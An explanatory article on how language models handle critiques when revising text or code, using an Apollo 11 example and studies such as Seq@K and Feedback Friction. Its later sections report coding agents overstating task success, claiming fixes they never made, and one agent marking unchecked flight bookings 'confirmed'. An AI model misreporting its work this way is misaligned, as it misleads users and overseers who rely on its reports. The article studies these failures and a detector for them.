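# How model revisions ignore, partly apply or over-apply a critique

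## What a critique asks of a revision

Critique-guided revision is a way to improve the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The original output can be prose or code. The critique is a set of written comments that state what is wrong with the original and sometimes how to fix it. It can come from a person, another model or the same model in a second pass. The revision is the new version that a model produces after receiving the critique.

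Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, also include the instruction that led to the original. They write the process as (x, y₀, c, y₁), where x is the instruction, y₀ the original, c the critique and y₁ the revision. The revision must still follow the instruction. If someone asked for five sentences about a space mission, a revision as long as a book chapter is wrong even if it satisfies every comment.

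People often ask models to revise work after a critique. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that writing is the chatbot's most common use at work. According to a Harvard summary of the study, about two-thirds of those writing messages involve editing, critiquing or summarising existing text. Only part of that is revision after a critique. The pattern is more explicit with agents (models that carry out a task over several steps, often with tools). A user makes a request, the agent proposes a code edit, the user replies with specific complaints, and the agent revises. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, call this loop the dominant way people now use agents. A user who has complained about two things is likely to check only those two places, and can easily miss an unannounced change elsewhere.

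Revisions are also used to train models. Some training methods treat a revision as an example to imitate, as Scheurer, Campos and colleagues did in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). Others pair the revision with its original, marking the revision as preferred and the original as rejected. Kim and colleagues build such pairs and keep those in which the revision beats the original on overall quality. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) takes its pairs from neighbouring steps in a chain of small rewrites. Either way, the model learns from everything in the revision, including a criticised error left in place and any changes the critique didn't ask for. A filter on overall quality may miss these problems, since a revision that ignored the critique but became more fluent could pass.

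### An example: five sentences on Apollo 11

Suppose a model has written this paragraph about the first crewed landing on the Moon:

1. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1968.
2. Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the surface while Collins stayed in orbit.
3. Their EVA lasted about two and a half hours.
4. They brought back about 21.5 kilograms of lunar material.
5. The landing came seven years after Kennedy's 1961 speech.

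In a critique, a reader says that the year should be 1969, that "EVA" is undefined, and that sentence 2 should be corrected because Collins also walked on the Moon.

The comment about the year is right, since NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Overview* dates the landing to 20 July 1969. The comment about EVA (extravehicular activity, an astronaut's time outside the spacecraft) is also right. The comment about Collins is false, because the same overview has only Armstrong and Aldrin on the surface, with Collins piloting the command module, Columbia. The figure of 21.5 kilograms is correct, since Space.com's *Apollo 11* gives 21.55.

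Each of the three comments is a point, meaning one separable complaint or request. Points are the unit for measuring how far a revision followed a critique. The points here are easy to separate, but real critiques are messier because a single sentence can contain more than one. For example, "the dates and the jargon need work" contains two points.

A point in a critique counts as addressed when the revision no longer has the problem. To fix an unexplained "EVA", for example, the model could spell out "extravehicular activity" and add a short explanation, or it could replace the abbreviation with "moonwalk". A change of wording or layout that leaves the problem in place is a cosmetic edit.

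The comment about Collins is a mistaken critique because it describes a problem that the original does not have. A critique is also mistaken if it requests a change that would make the text worse, and the term can apply to a single bad point in an otherwise sound critique. A model should respond to the Collins comment by leaving sentence 2 unchanged and telling the reader why.

Sentence 5 must also change, although the reader never mentioned it. Its phrase "seven years after Kennedy's 1961 speech" was wrong but consistent with the year 1968. Correcting the year to 1969 makes the paragraph contradict itself unless "seven years" also becomes "eight years". This is a required follow-on change, one that the critique does not mention but that a correct fix makes necessary somewhere else. Similarly, renaming a function means renaming it everywhere the program calls it.

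Some revision instructions forbid such changes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes an "edit-only" prompt that tells the model to follow only the critique. If the critique identifies a factual error, the model may replace that single piece of information but may not fix other errors. This rule makes sense if the aim is to see how useful the critique alone is. Under it, the revised Apollo paragraph would have 1969 at the top and seven years at the bottom.

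The rest of the original is protected content, which neither the critique nor any required follow-on change gives a reason to alter. Sentences 2 and 4 are protected in full, as are parts of the sentences that do need work, such as "20 July" and "about two and a half hours". Sentence 2 is protected even though the critique expressly targets it, because a false complaint is no reason to alter a true sentence. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which deals with systems that research and write long reports, uses a similar idea, "preserving content outside the feedback's scope". If that scope were taken literally as whatever the critique mentions, a revision of the Apollo paragraph could wrongly alter sentence 2 and could not make the change that sentence 5 needs.

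Any change to protected content is a collateral change, even a harmless one such as turning "kilograms" into "kg" in sentence 4.

A faithful revision, then, looks like this:

> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the surface for about two and a half hours while Collins stayed in orbit. They brought back about 21.5 kilograms of lunar material. The landing came eight years after Kennedy's 1961 speech.

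The whole job comes to one digit, one short explanation and one word.

### Seven ways to get it wrong

The model can return the five sentences unchanged. This is the easiest failure to detect, because a program can compare the two texts character by character. But an unchanged text would get full marks if judged only on preservation, because it keeps all the protected content and happens to handle the Collins point correctly.

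A cosmetic edit takes more reading to catch:

> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on July 20, 1968. Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the surface for about two and a half hours while Collins stayed in orbit.

The other two sentences are unchanged. A comparison with the original shows changes in exactly the places the reader complained about, so the revision appears to respond to the critique, but the year is still wrong and EVA is still unexplained. Yen and colleagues distinguish this failure from resubmitting an identical text because a program can detect an identical text, while someone has to read a changed one to see that the changes missed the feedback.

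A model can also claim a fix it never made. Models often send a note with the new text, and one might write "I've corrected the year to 1969 and explained EVA" above a paragraph that still has 1968 and an unexplained "EVA". In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) call this a "superficial fix" in their guidelines for human annotators: the response acknowledges the feedback in words, but the content stays the same or falls short of the request. The fault is in the note, whereas a cosmetic edit is a fault in the text itself and can come without a note. The false claim is arguably worse for the user, who may read only the note.

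In a partial correction the revision addresses some points and leaves others:

> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. […] Their EVA lasted about two and a half hours. […] The landing came eight years after Kennedy's 1961 speech.

The model made every change that the point about the year requires, including the follow-on change, but missed the point about EVA. The term also covers addressing only part of a single point, as when the model changes the year to 1969 but leaves "seven years" as it was. It does not cover declining the Collins point, which is not valid. A correct revision here applies two of the three points, so scoring it as if all three were valid would wrongly mark it down.

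That count rewards the next failure, which is applying the false point:

> Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins all walked on the surface.

Even if the rest of this revision is perfect, it contains a falsehood that the original did not. Judged by compliance alone, it is still the best of the revisions because it applies all three points. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, that training can encourage this kind of compliance. When the critique stays in the training example next to the revision, the model learns how to turn a critique into a revision, and it may learn to follow every critique, including wrong ones.

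Over-editing means making a larger change than the fix requires, even when the result is correct:

> Apollo 11's lander, Eagle, landed in the Sea of Tranquility on 20 July 1969, four days after leaving Cape Kennedy and eight years after Kennedy's 1961 speech. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon for about two and a half hours and collected about 21.5 kilograms of lunar material to bring home, while Michael Collins orbited in Columbia.

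Every statement in the revision is true, it addresses both valid points, and some readers would prefer it. But the user asked for corrections to a paragraph and got a different paragraph, and now has to check new facts and look for the old sentences. The same thing happens with code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes repairs that pass their tests, but in which the model solved the task again from scratch when a local patch would have been enough, or added checks and fallbacks.

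Regression is collateral change that does harm: something correct or satisfied before the revision is wrong or missing after it. Take the faithful revision and alter one word in sentence 4:

> They brought back about 21.5 pounds of lunar material.

That is less than half the true weight. Dropping sentence 4 altogether would also be a regression. Whether an edit is a regression depends little on its size, since this one changed a single word, while the over-edited paragraph above replaced nearly everything and broke nothing. Putting Collins on the Moon is also a regression, because it makes a true and protected sentence false. It deserves a separate name because the error came from the critique, whereas nobody suggested changing the unit to pounds.

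### Why one score cannot tell them apart

These failures mix freely. Suppose a model replies that all three comments are now taken care of, and sends this:

> On 20 July 1969, Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins walked on the Moon for about two and a half hours, reaching a goal Kennedy had set seven years before.

The revision corrects the year but still doesn't explain EVA, so the correction is partial and the accompanying note is false. The revision also puts Collins on the Moon, has a seven where there should be an eight, merges five sentences into one, and drops the lunar material. Most combinations of these failures are possible. However, a text returned word for word can't be over-edited or contain a regression, though it can still come with a false note.

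Suppose a rater gives each revision one mark for each of five things: giving the right year, explaining EVA (or making an explanation unnecessary), placing Collins in orbit, saying eight years, and giving the right weight.

| Revision | Year | EVA | Collins | Eight years | Weight | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Cosmetic | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
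| Claimed but not made | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Partial | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| False point applied | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| Regressed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Over-edited | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Faithful | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

Three revisions get 4 marks each, but they need different remedies. If the revision is partial, the user can repeat the request. If the model applied the false point, someone has to check the critique. The wrong weight can only be found by comparing the revision with the original. The over-edited paragraph gets the same mark as the faithful one, and a rater who judged by general impression might well rank it first.

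Kim and colleagues similarly argue that a better revision does not show that the critique was useful. A capable model may improve a text without following the critique, and a model may be unable to carry out a sound critique. The researchers therefore give all four texts to a model judge (a language model prompted to score outputs in place of a human rater), which marks separately whether the critique is valid, whether the revision follows it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether everything still fits the original instruction. The judge then produces a single score from 1 to 10, and only that score is used in training. None of the separate marks directly checks protected content, so the judge could miss the 21.5 pounds.

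Don-Yehiya and colleagues have their model judge report separately on whether the revision broke anything else, but their human annotators answer only Yes or No. A No can mean that the model ignored the feedback, applied only part of it, claimed to have applied it without doing so, or applied it but damaged another part of the answer.

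## Unchanged outputs and edits that miss the problem

Suppose the reader of the Apollo paragraph says only that the year is wrong, and the new version still has a wrong year. The model may have returned the paragraph verbatim, made a cosmetic edit that rearranged the date but kept 1968, or tried to correct the year and failed, for instance by changing it to 1970. Repeating the complaint might be enough in the first two cases, but in the third, someone probably needs to give the model the right year.

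Character-by-character comparison catches verbatim copies but misses near-copies, such as code that comes back with one new comment and runs exactly as before. If the task has a checkable answer, a program can also compare the final answers or rerun the tests. This shows whether the problem is still there, but not whether the model tried to fix it. When code fails the same test twice, the model might have only renamed a variable, or it might have thoroughly rewritten the faulty part and introduced a new bug. To tell which, a person or a model judge has to read the critique alongside both versions. Most prose has no tests, so checking even the 1970 error requires a reader who knows the date.

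### Up to five attempts, with feedback after each failure

Yen and colleagues published Seq@K in October 2026 as a way to measure how well models use feedback. A model attempts a task, and a checker passes or fails the attempt. For code the checker is a set of tests, and for most other tasks it is a model judge with a rubric (a list of requirements). After a failure the model gets feedback and tries again, with its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. The run stops at the first pass or after K attempts, usually five. The score is the share of tasks that the model passes within that limit:

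Seq@K = (1/N) Σᵢ E[max V(yᵢₜ) over t = 1, …, K]

N is the number of tasks, yᵢₜ is attempt t on task i, and V is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. E is the expected value, used because a model's answers vary from run to run. The more common measure, Pass@K, has the same form, but the model makes each of the K attempts independently, without feedback or access to its earlier work. Comparing the two gives an idea of how much of a model's improvement comes from feedback and how much would have come from extra tries anyway.

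The two kinds of gain seem largely unrelated. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, their correlation was −0.08, although the 95% interval is wide (−0.47 to +0.31). Feedback can make the two gains differ widely, as it did for four models on two sets of coding tasks, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro. The feedback listed up to two failed tests, with the function call, the expected output and the actual output.

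| Model | Revised attempts identical to the previous one | MBPP Pro: passed in five independent tries / with feedback | HumanEval Pro: passed in five independent tries / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 63.7% / 98.5% | 35.8% / 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 52.6% / 97.8% | 25.0% / 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 59.3% / 77.0% | 34.2% / 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48% | 45.2% / 67.4% | 32.5% / 45.8% |

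Of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts, 48% were exact copies of code that had just failed, even though the prompt was to review the feedback and provide an improved answer. Because this is a share of attempts and a run that never passes contributes four of them, tasks on which the model is stuck count for more. DeepSeek V3.2 copied itself only 6% of the time and still failed more than 40% of the HumanEval Pro tasks, so copying can't be its main problem.

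One task shows how a model can repeat its code from round to round. The task was to write a function that detects a negative balance in one account and a second function that extends the check to several accounts. The task description mistakenly gave the first function's header, `below_zero`, for both, but the tests called `any_account_below_zero`, a name the models saw only in the feedback. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function on the second attempt, kept the logic and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash used `below_zero` and submitted the same code in its next two attempts. Its fourth attempt included a remark about the mismatch but kept the name, and its fifth returned to the original code.

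Edits that miss the problem are harder to count than unchanged outputs. In one case that Yen and colleagues found by reading, a side-hustle advisor is instructed to decline off-topic questions, and a user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question and received feedback that it should have declined. Its revisions kept arguing that painting is still relevant and changed only the recommended side hustle, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. GPT-5.2 failed all five attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

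GPT-5.2's edits are slightly more than cosmetic because pet portraits are a different suggestion, not just different wording, but nobody had complained about the original suggestion. The other case is a purely cosmetic edit. A 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest training plan from a strength-training coach for women aged 18 to 70. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly refused, but the rubric required the refusal to explicitly give the user's gender as the reason. Every revision reworded the refusal but still based it on the netball team. A quick reader could easily pass that, since playing on a men's team strongly suggests the user's gender.

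Such persistent failures may be uncommon on instruction-following tasks like the side-hustle one. When Yen and colleagues gave seven models a verdict on each requirement after every failed attempt, the models solved 93% to 100% of 30 such tasks within five attempts, compared with 50% to 83% in five independent attempts.

### How a model sorted 842 revisions

Yen and colleagues used a model to annotate revisions and estimate how often they miss the feedback. The researchers began with 14 examples found by hand, some of which they happened to notice during the study. They used these and 11 randomly chosen tasks to write instructions for an annotator. Two Claude models tested the instructions on 68 revisions, and the researchers changed the wording where the two disagreed, then froze it. Claude Opus 5.5 then annotated revisions on 102 other tasks.

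For each revision the annotator saw the task, the rubric, the feedback, the versions before and after, and a line-by-line comparison. It did not see which model had written the revision or whether the revision had passed. It listed every change that the feedback asked for and marked whether each request was valid. Then it recorded whether the revision met the request fully, partly or not at all, with a quotation as evidence. The category followed from those labels, leaving out invalid requests:

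| Category | Rule | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | met no request, even in part | 186 (22%) |
| Addresses some | met at least one request fully or partly, but not all of them fully | 289 (34%) |
| Addresses all | fully met every request | 367 (44%) |

The 22% combines verbatim copies, cosmetic edits and real attempts that failed. The published counts don't separate these, so the figure isn't a rate of cosmetic edits. It also depends on the mix of models and tasks. The coding revisions came from the four models in the table above, including the one that copied its own output half the time. A revision that fixed one point and made a cosmetic edit at another is counted under "addresses some" instead.

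The labels are uncertain too, because no person labelled any of the 842. Claude Sonnet independently annotated a sample of 165 revisions and chose the same category for 80% of them, a kappa of 0.73 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). On the domain-reasoning tasks, which include the netball request, kappa fell to 0.53. Annotators can disagree, for example, about whether a refusal that mentions a men's team partly meets a request to name the user's gender. An annotator who thinks it does would label the revision "addresses some" instead of "unhelpful".

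Two Claude models could also agree because they make the same mistakes, and three of the models tested were Claude models. The researchers checked that all 2,029 quotations occur in the revisions, which rules out invented quotations, but the annotator could still have misjudged a real one.

Even a revision that met every request often failed the task, in part because it broke a requirement that had passed before.

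### Feedback from a writer who has the answer

A model can't act on information that the feedback leaves out, so *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback that was about as good as it can be. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model, which has the correct answer and a full worked solution where one exists, explains where the solver went wrong without giving the answer away. A filter masks the answer if the feedback includes it anyway. The solver then tries again with the whole history in view, for up to ten rounds. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback, and the solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The solvers are all from April 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are dated.

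The researchers compared each solver with a target, the accuracy it would reach by making full use of the feedback. They set the target below 100% where the feedback was faulty. Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, even the best models ended 15–25% short, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 3–8% short. Detailed feedback still helped. Llama 4 Maverick got 73.3% on AIME with it, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

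On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the solvers often kept returning to one or two options after receiving feedback that these were wrong. Ten rounds should have allowed them to find the answer by elimination.

To find out why questions remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the two Claude solvers' failures, based on their exchanges, as feedback resistance, poor feedback or something else. Resistance accounted for 62.8% to 64.6% of the failures on MMLU Pro (a broad exam-style benchmark), about 72% on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 85.7% to 100% on GPQA, and 100% on AIME. Two people labelled a sample of 50 errors from each task, and their labels agreed with o4-mini's 96% of the time.

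That is good evidence that the feedback was usually sound, but much weaker evidence that the solvers resisted it. The instructions for o4-mini define the category as a model that "fails to incorporate feedback properly", so a solver that followed the feedback but then made an algebra mistake could get the same label as one that ignored it. A more accurate name for the category would be "still wrong after good feedback". The instructions also included a label for problems that are too complicated for the model, but the published table has no separate column for these.

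Even the paper's own example of resistance is doubtful. The question is which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Llama 4 Scout answers wheat and cites Norman Borlaug's work. It then receives feedback that the revolution began with "a specific cereal", which isn't named, and a recommendation to look at the historical timeline again. Scout answers wheat again. But histories of the Green Revolution commonly start with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the benchmark's answer may be wrong and Scout may have been right to keep its own. Either way, the feedback gave Scout very little information for a correction.

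### What predicted a failure to change

Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes, including familiarity with the subject. If frequent exposure in training makes a model's answers harder to revise, models should be harder to correct about famous people and places. The researchers used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for familiarity and found no consistent pattern. Harder problems didn't always lead to smaller improvements either. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it was initially worse at the six-digit problems.

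The three Llama models mostly did not get stuck on the same questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one model never solved, only two were missed by all three. This counts against the idea that a few broken or impossible questions cause the plateau. The overlap was larger on AIME, where all three models missed five of the 14 questions that at least one never solved.

Confidence did predict failure. The researchers drew 50 answers from the solver, grouped them by final answer, and computed the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. If all 50 answers agree, H is zero. At low entropy the solvers corrected almost none of their initial errors, while at higher entropy they corrected 40% to 80%. An earlier abstract of the paper listed overconfidence among the causes the researchers had ruled out. In the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference, which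 is the version to rely on, Jiang and colleagues instead report that confidence predicts resistance.

The paper measures the solver's confidence by the entropy of 50 samples. According to the paper's definition, the solver's prompt already included its previous answer and the feedback when it produced these samples. A solver that gives the same wrong answer 50 times in that situation is already failing to use the feedback, so the entropy partly measures the failure it is supposed to explain.

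To get the solvers to move away from their wrong answers, the researchers also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, by 0.15 in each round. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly changed. Next they combined the higher temperature with a ban on earlier wrong answers. The solver produced 25 answers, a program removed any that repeated an earlier final answer, and one of the rest became the new attempt. If none were left, the program picked one of the 25 at random.

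The ban helped on all the benchmarks tested, though the solvers still fell short of the target. On multiple-choice questions, part of the gain may have come from elimination alone, since a solver can find the answer without using the content of the feedback once a program has ruled out three of the four options.

### Anchoring, misreading and inability

A model is anchored if seeing its earlier answer makes it more likely to give that answer again. Exact copies of failed code and repeated returns to the same multiple-choice option look like anchoring. Banning old answers helps, which also suggests anchoring. But a model can also repeat an answer because it would have given it anyway, as Scout would if it said wheat in every fresh conversation.

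Comparisons by Yen and colleagues allow a rough check on whether seeing a failed attempt makes the next one worse. Qwen3 Coder Flash passed 32.5% of the HumanEval Pro tasks in five independent tries, and the same share when it could see its failed code and was told only that the code had failed. On the domain-reasoning tasks, models given the same kind of information repaired 34.4% of the requirements they had first failed, against 36.5% in independent tries, a difference well within the margin of error. If seeing the old attempt did great damage, these scores should have dropped. But knowing that the attempt had failed could have offset some of the damage, so the results don't rule out anchoring.

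Replacing the earlier attempts with a summary is another partial test, since it removes the exact wording that a model might copy. The summary changed success by less than two points on the coding tasks, but lowered it by 6.1 points on the domain-reasoning tasks and by 14.4 on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks. Apparently, the details in the full history helped the models more than seeing the earlier attempts hurt them.

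Misreading is more plausible where the feedback is indirect. In the netball case, the critic had the rubric but gave its feedback as probing questions, so it may never have told DeepSeek V4 Pro plainly what was missing. On such tasks, models repaired 36.8% of the failed requirements when the critic couldn't see the rubric, about the same as with no feedback, and 73.8% when it could. A model that seems to ignore criticism can therefore be responding to criticism that missed the relevant problem.

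Misreading explains the renaming case less well, because Qwen3 Coder Flash described the mismatch in its own words but kept the old name. A conflict between the task and the feedback might explain it better. The task's header gave one name, the tests used another, and the model followed the header. The model's own report of what it understood wouldn't settle the question, since the solvers in *Feedback Friction* reported understanding the feedback more than 95% of the time.

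In calculation and hard reasoning, inability probably explains more of the failures than the word "resistance" suggests. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, solvers multiplied five-digit numbers in base 16. The feedback showed the partial products and hid only the final sum, but no solver got above 20% after ten rounds. Both Claude solvers came close to 100% on ordinary five-digit multiplication, even though that feedback hid the partial products too. It would be odd for the same models to accept correction in base 10 and refuse it in base 16, so it's more likely that they couldn't do the base-16 arithmetic reliably.

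On MMLU Pro, too, most of the questions that Llama 3.3 still failed after feedback were ones it could rarely solve without it. The researchers put each question to the model 100 times without feedback and grouped the questions by how often it got them right. The published percentages imply that about 103 questions remained unsolved after the last round of feedback. About 78 of these were from the group that the model had answered correctly at most 10% of the time.

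Feedback can still help when ability is low. In that same group, it raised accuracy from 8.6% to 69.6%. A model's low success rate can come from missing knowledge or from a firm but false belief.

Inability is a poor explanation for the side-hustle case, because GPT-5.2 can surely write the one sentence needed to decline an off-topic question. The failure to add numbers in base 16 has a different explanation, so a study that pools such tasks into one rate of "unaddressed feedback" will average over different problems.

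### Evidence that would separate unwillingness from inability

"Unwillingness" needs a definition that doesn't depend on what a model wants. A workable one is that the model can produce the corrected output under some conditions, but doesn't when given its earlier answer and a clear, valid critique. Showing unwillingness therefore requires evidence that the model can do what the critique asks, as well as evidence that it failed to revise.

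The rectangle problem in *Feedback Friction* is a good candidate for such a test. The task is to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2. If the rectangle is divided into four equal quarters, each quarter has a diagonal running from the rectangle's centre to one of its corners, and the perpendicular bisector of that diagonal cuts the quarter in half. Llama 4 Scout treated the region as a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4. The feedback explained that perpendicular bisectors, which generally slant, form the region's boundary. Scout's second attempt mentioned the bisectors but described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again. We can't tell from the transcript alone why it adopted the feedback's vocabulary but kept the mistake.

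A first experiment would give Scout the problem and the fact about the bisectors in a new conversation, without its earlier attempt. If it answered 1/2 much more often, the earlier attempt was making it less likely to reach that answer. Neither study ran this condition. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* always saw their full history, and the independent tries in Seq@K came with no feedback. A useful variant would keep the failed solution but present it as another person's work. If Scout then succeeded, that would suggest it is less likely to abandon an answer when the answer is presented as its own.

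If Scout failed in the new conversation too, an experimenter could restate the feedback more plainly, perhaps describing where each line crosses the rectangle, but leave the model to work out the area. Success would then suggest that Scout had misread the original feedback. If it still failed, the experimenter could draw the region and ask only for its area. A model that can't find the area of a region it has been given can't do the task, regardless of how it interprets the critique. Each condition needs many samples, because a single right answer could be luck.

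A simpler test for the netball refusal is to ask DeepSeek V4 Pro in a new conversation to write a refusal that explicitly gives the user's gender as the reason. If it does so easily, that rules out inability. It could still have misunderstood the critic's questions, or its training may have discouraged it from turning people away because of their gender. Putting the same plain request under the original refusal would separate these two explanations by showing whether the new version still gives the netball team as the reason.

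## Fixes that are claimed but not made

A revision often comes with a note in which the model reports what it changed. The note can be right or wrong regardless of how good the revision is. For example, a model can fix every problem but miscount its changes, or fix nothing and admit it. Users therefore have to check both whether the revision addresses each point of the critique and whether the note matches the revision.

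Take the two valid points about the Apollo paragraph, the wrong year and the unexplained "EVA". There are four basic cases:

| What the model changed | What it reported | Kind of report |
|---|---|---|
| The year, "seven years" and EVA | "I changed 1968 to 1969 and seven years to eight, and explained EVA." | Accurate |
| The year and "seven years" | "I corrected the year. EVA is still unexplained." | Honest about partial work |
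| Only the year | "All the date problems are fixed." | Overstated |
| The year and "seven years" | "I corrected the year and explained EVA." | Describes a change that does not exist |

An overstated report has a real change behind it, but a smaller one than the reader would expect.

### Why a false report costs more than a failed fix

If the model falsely reports that it explained EVA, the user has no reason to look for the problem and may publish the paragraph. An accurate report would leave the text just as bad, but the user would know to ask again or add the explanation. False reports matter most for long documents and large code changes, which few people will reread in full.

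A false claim can also spread into later work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that announced progress while booking flights without checking the page. The agent then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete.

Some evidence suggests that confident reports mislead model judges. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service tasks in which a program could check in the database whether the agent had done what it claimed. When an agent's messages contained wording such as "successfully", the judges' completion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the actual outcome. The best judge set-up scored 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.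 People may be harder to mislead, but Advani did not test them.

### What developers complain about

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents for breakdowns. They counted a breakdown only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted possible breakdowns and then rejected those the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

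Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the breakdown episodes, which is not the share of all sessions or reports that were false. Only violations of an explicit constraint (38.33%) and misreadings of the developer's intent (26.95%) were more common, and an episode could have more than one label. In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also violated a constraint; for example, it claimed to have met a condition when the required file was missing. These episodes are the closest match to a model falsely claiming to have addressed a point in a critique.

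The share of breakdowns with inaccurate self-reporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but breakdowns became rarer overall, so false reports may not have become more frequent. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

The method can't find false reports that developers believed, or ones they noticed and corrected without complaining. The first kind is more worrying, so the complaints probably give an incomplete picture of the problem.

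### What the agents misreported

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started from 1,221 of the self-reporting annotations made by Tang and colleagues. They kept cases where a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This gave them 395 claims.

The researchers compared each claim with the user's request and the log of the agent's edits, commands and results. For 56 claims, they couldn't tell from the log what had happened. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.757.

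In one case, a user complained about errors caused by missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before the rest of the program needs them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked at the routine again and found that it discarded every block of database commands, because each block began with a comment. A comparison of the two versions of the code would have shown a relevant change, but the agent was wrong to claim that the change solved the problem.

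Such overstatements of success were by far the largest category:

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some controls still had text boxes instead of the requested dropdown |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Fourteen pending tasks reported, when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A possible cause of silent audio presented as the established cause |
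| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix described as part of a set of changes that had been finalised before the fix existed |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a claim can belong to several categories. The largest group within overstated success was overstated completeness, with 110 claims in which the agent said it had covered everything but had missed a required part, such as the remaining text boxes. In another 71 claims, the change didn't work under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. The database case belongs to a group of 56, in which the agent treated a real edit or a limited test as proof that something else worked.

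Outright invention seems less common in this collection. The group closest to it contains 13 claims that misreported whether an action took place, when it did, or what it changed. For example, one agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only supporting code. These proportions cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so they could differ for errors that nobody caught.

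Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.71 minutes. Some of that time went into finishing or repairing the work, which would have been necessary after an honest report too.

Yang and colleagues also annotated false or unsupported claims in 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100. The rate is high partly because a long report was counted even if it contained only one such claim. Claims that went beyond what the log established also counted, so some of them may have been true. The sample covers coding work in general, not only revisions that follow a critique.

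*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review with a description. Only 1.7% of 23,247 agent-written pull requests had a description that badly mismatched the code. However, the study measured mismatch with a formula that considers, for example, whether the description is long enough for the size of the change and whether the agent edited the kinds of files it mentioned. In a sample labelled by people, the formula detected only 55% of the clear mismatches. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally resemble their code changes in meaning, but this is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate. "All the date problems are fixed" is close in meaning to an edit that changes a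 date, even if "seven years" is still wrong.

### Checking claims against the log

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, from GPT-6 Astra and their categories of false claims. It extracts the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the log of the preceding work, and gives a verdict with evidence. It has no access to any later complaint from the user. As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

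| | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct | Overall score (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 59.71% | 78.75% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a "Load more" button for more entries. FaithDetector caught this and the baseline didn't. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm over a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent hadn't checked afterwards that the file was there.

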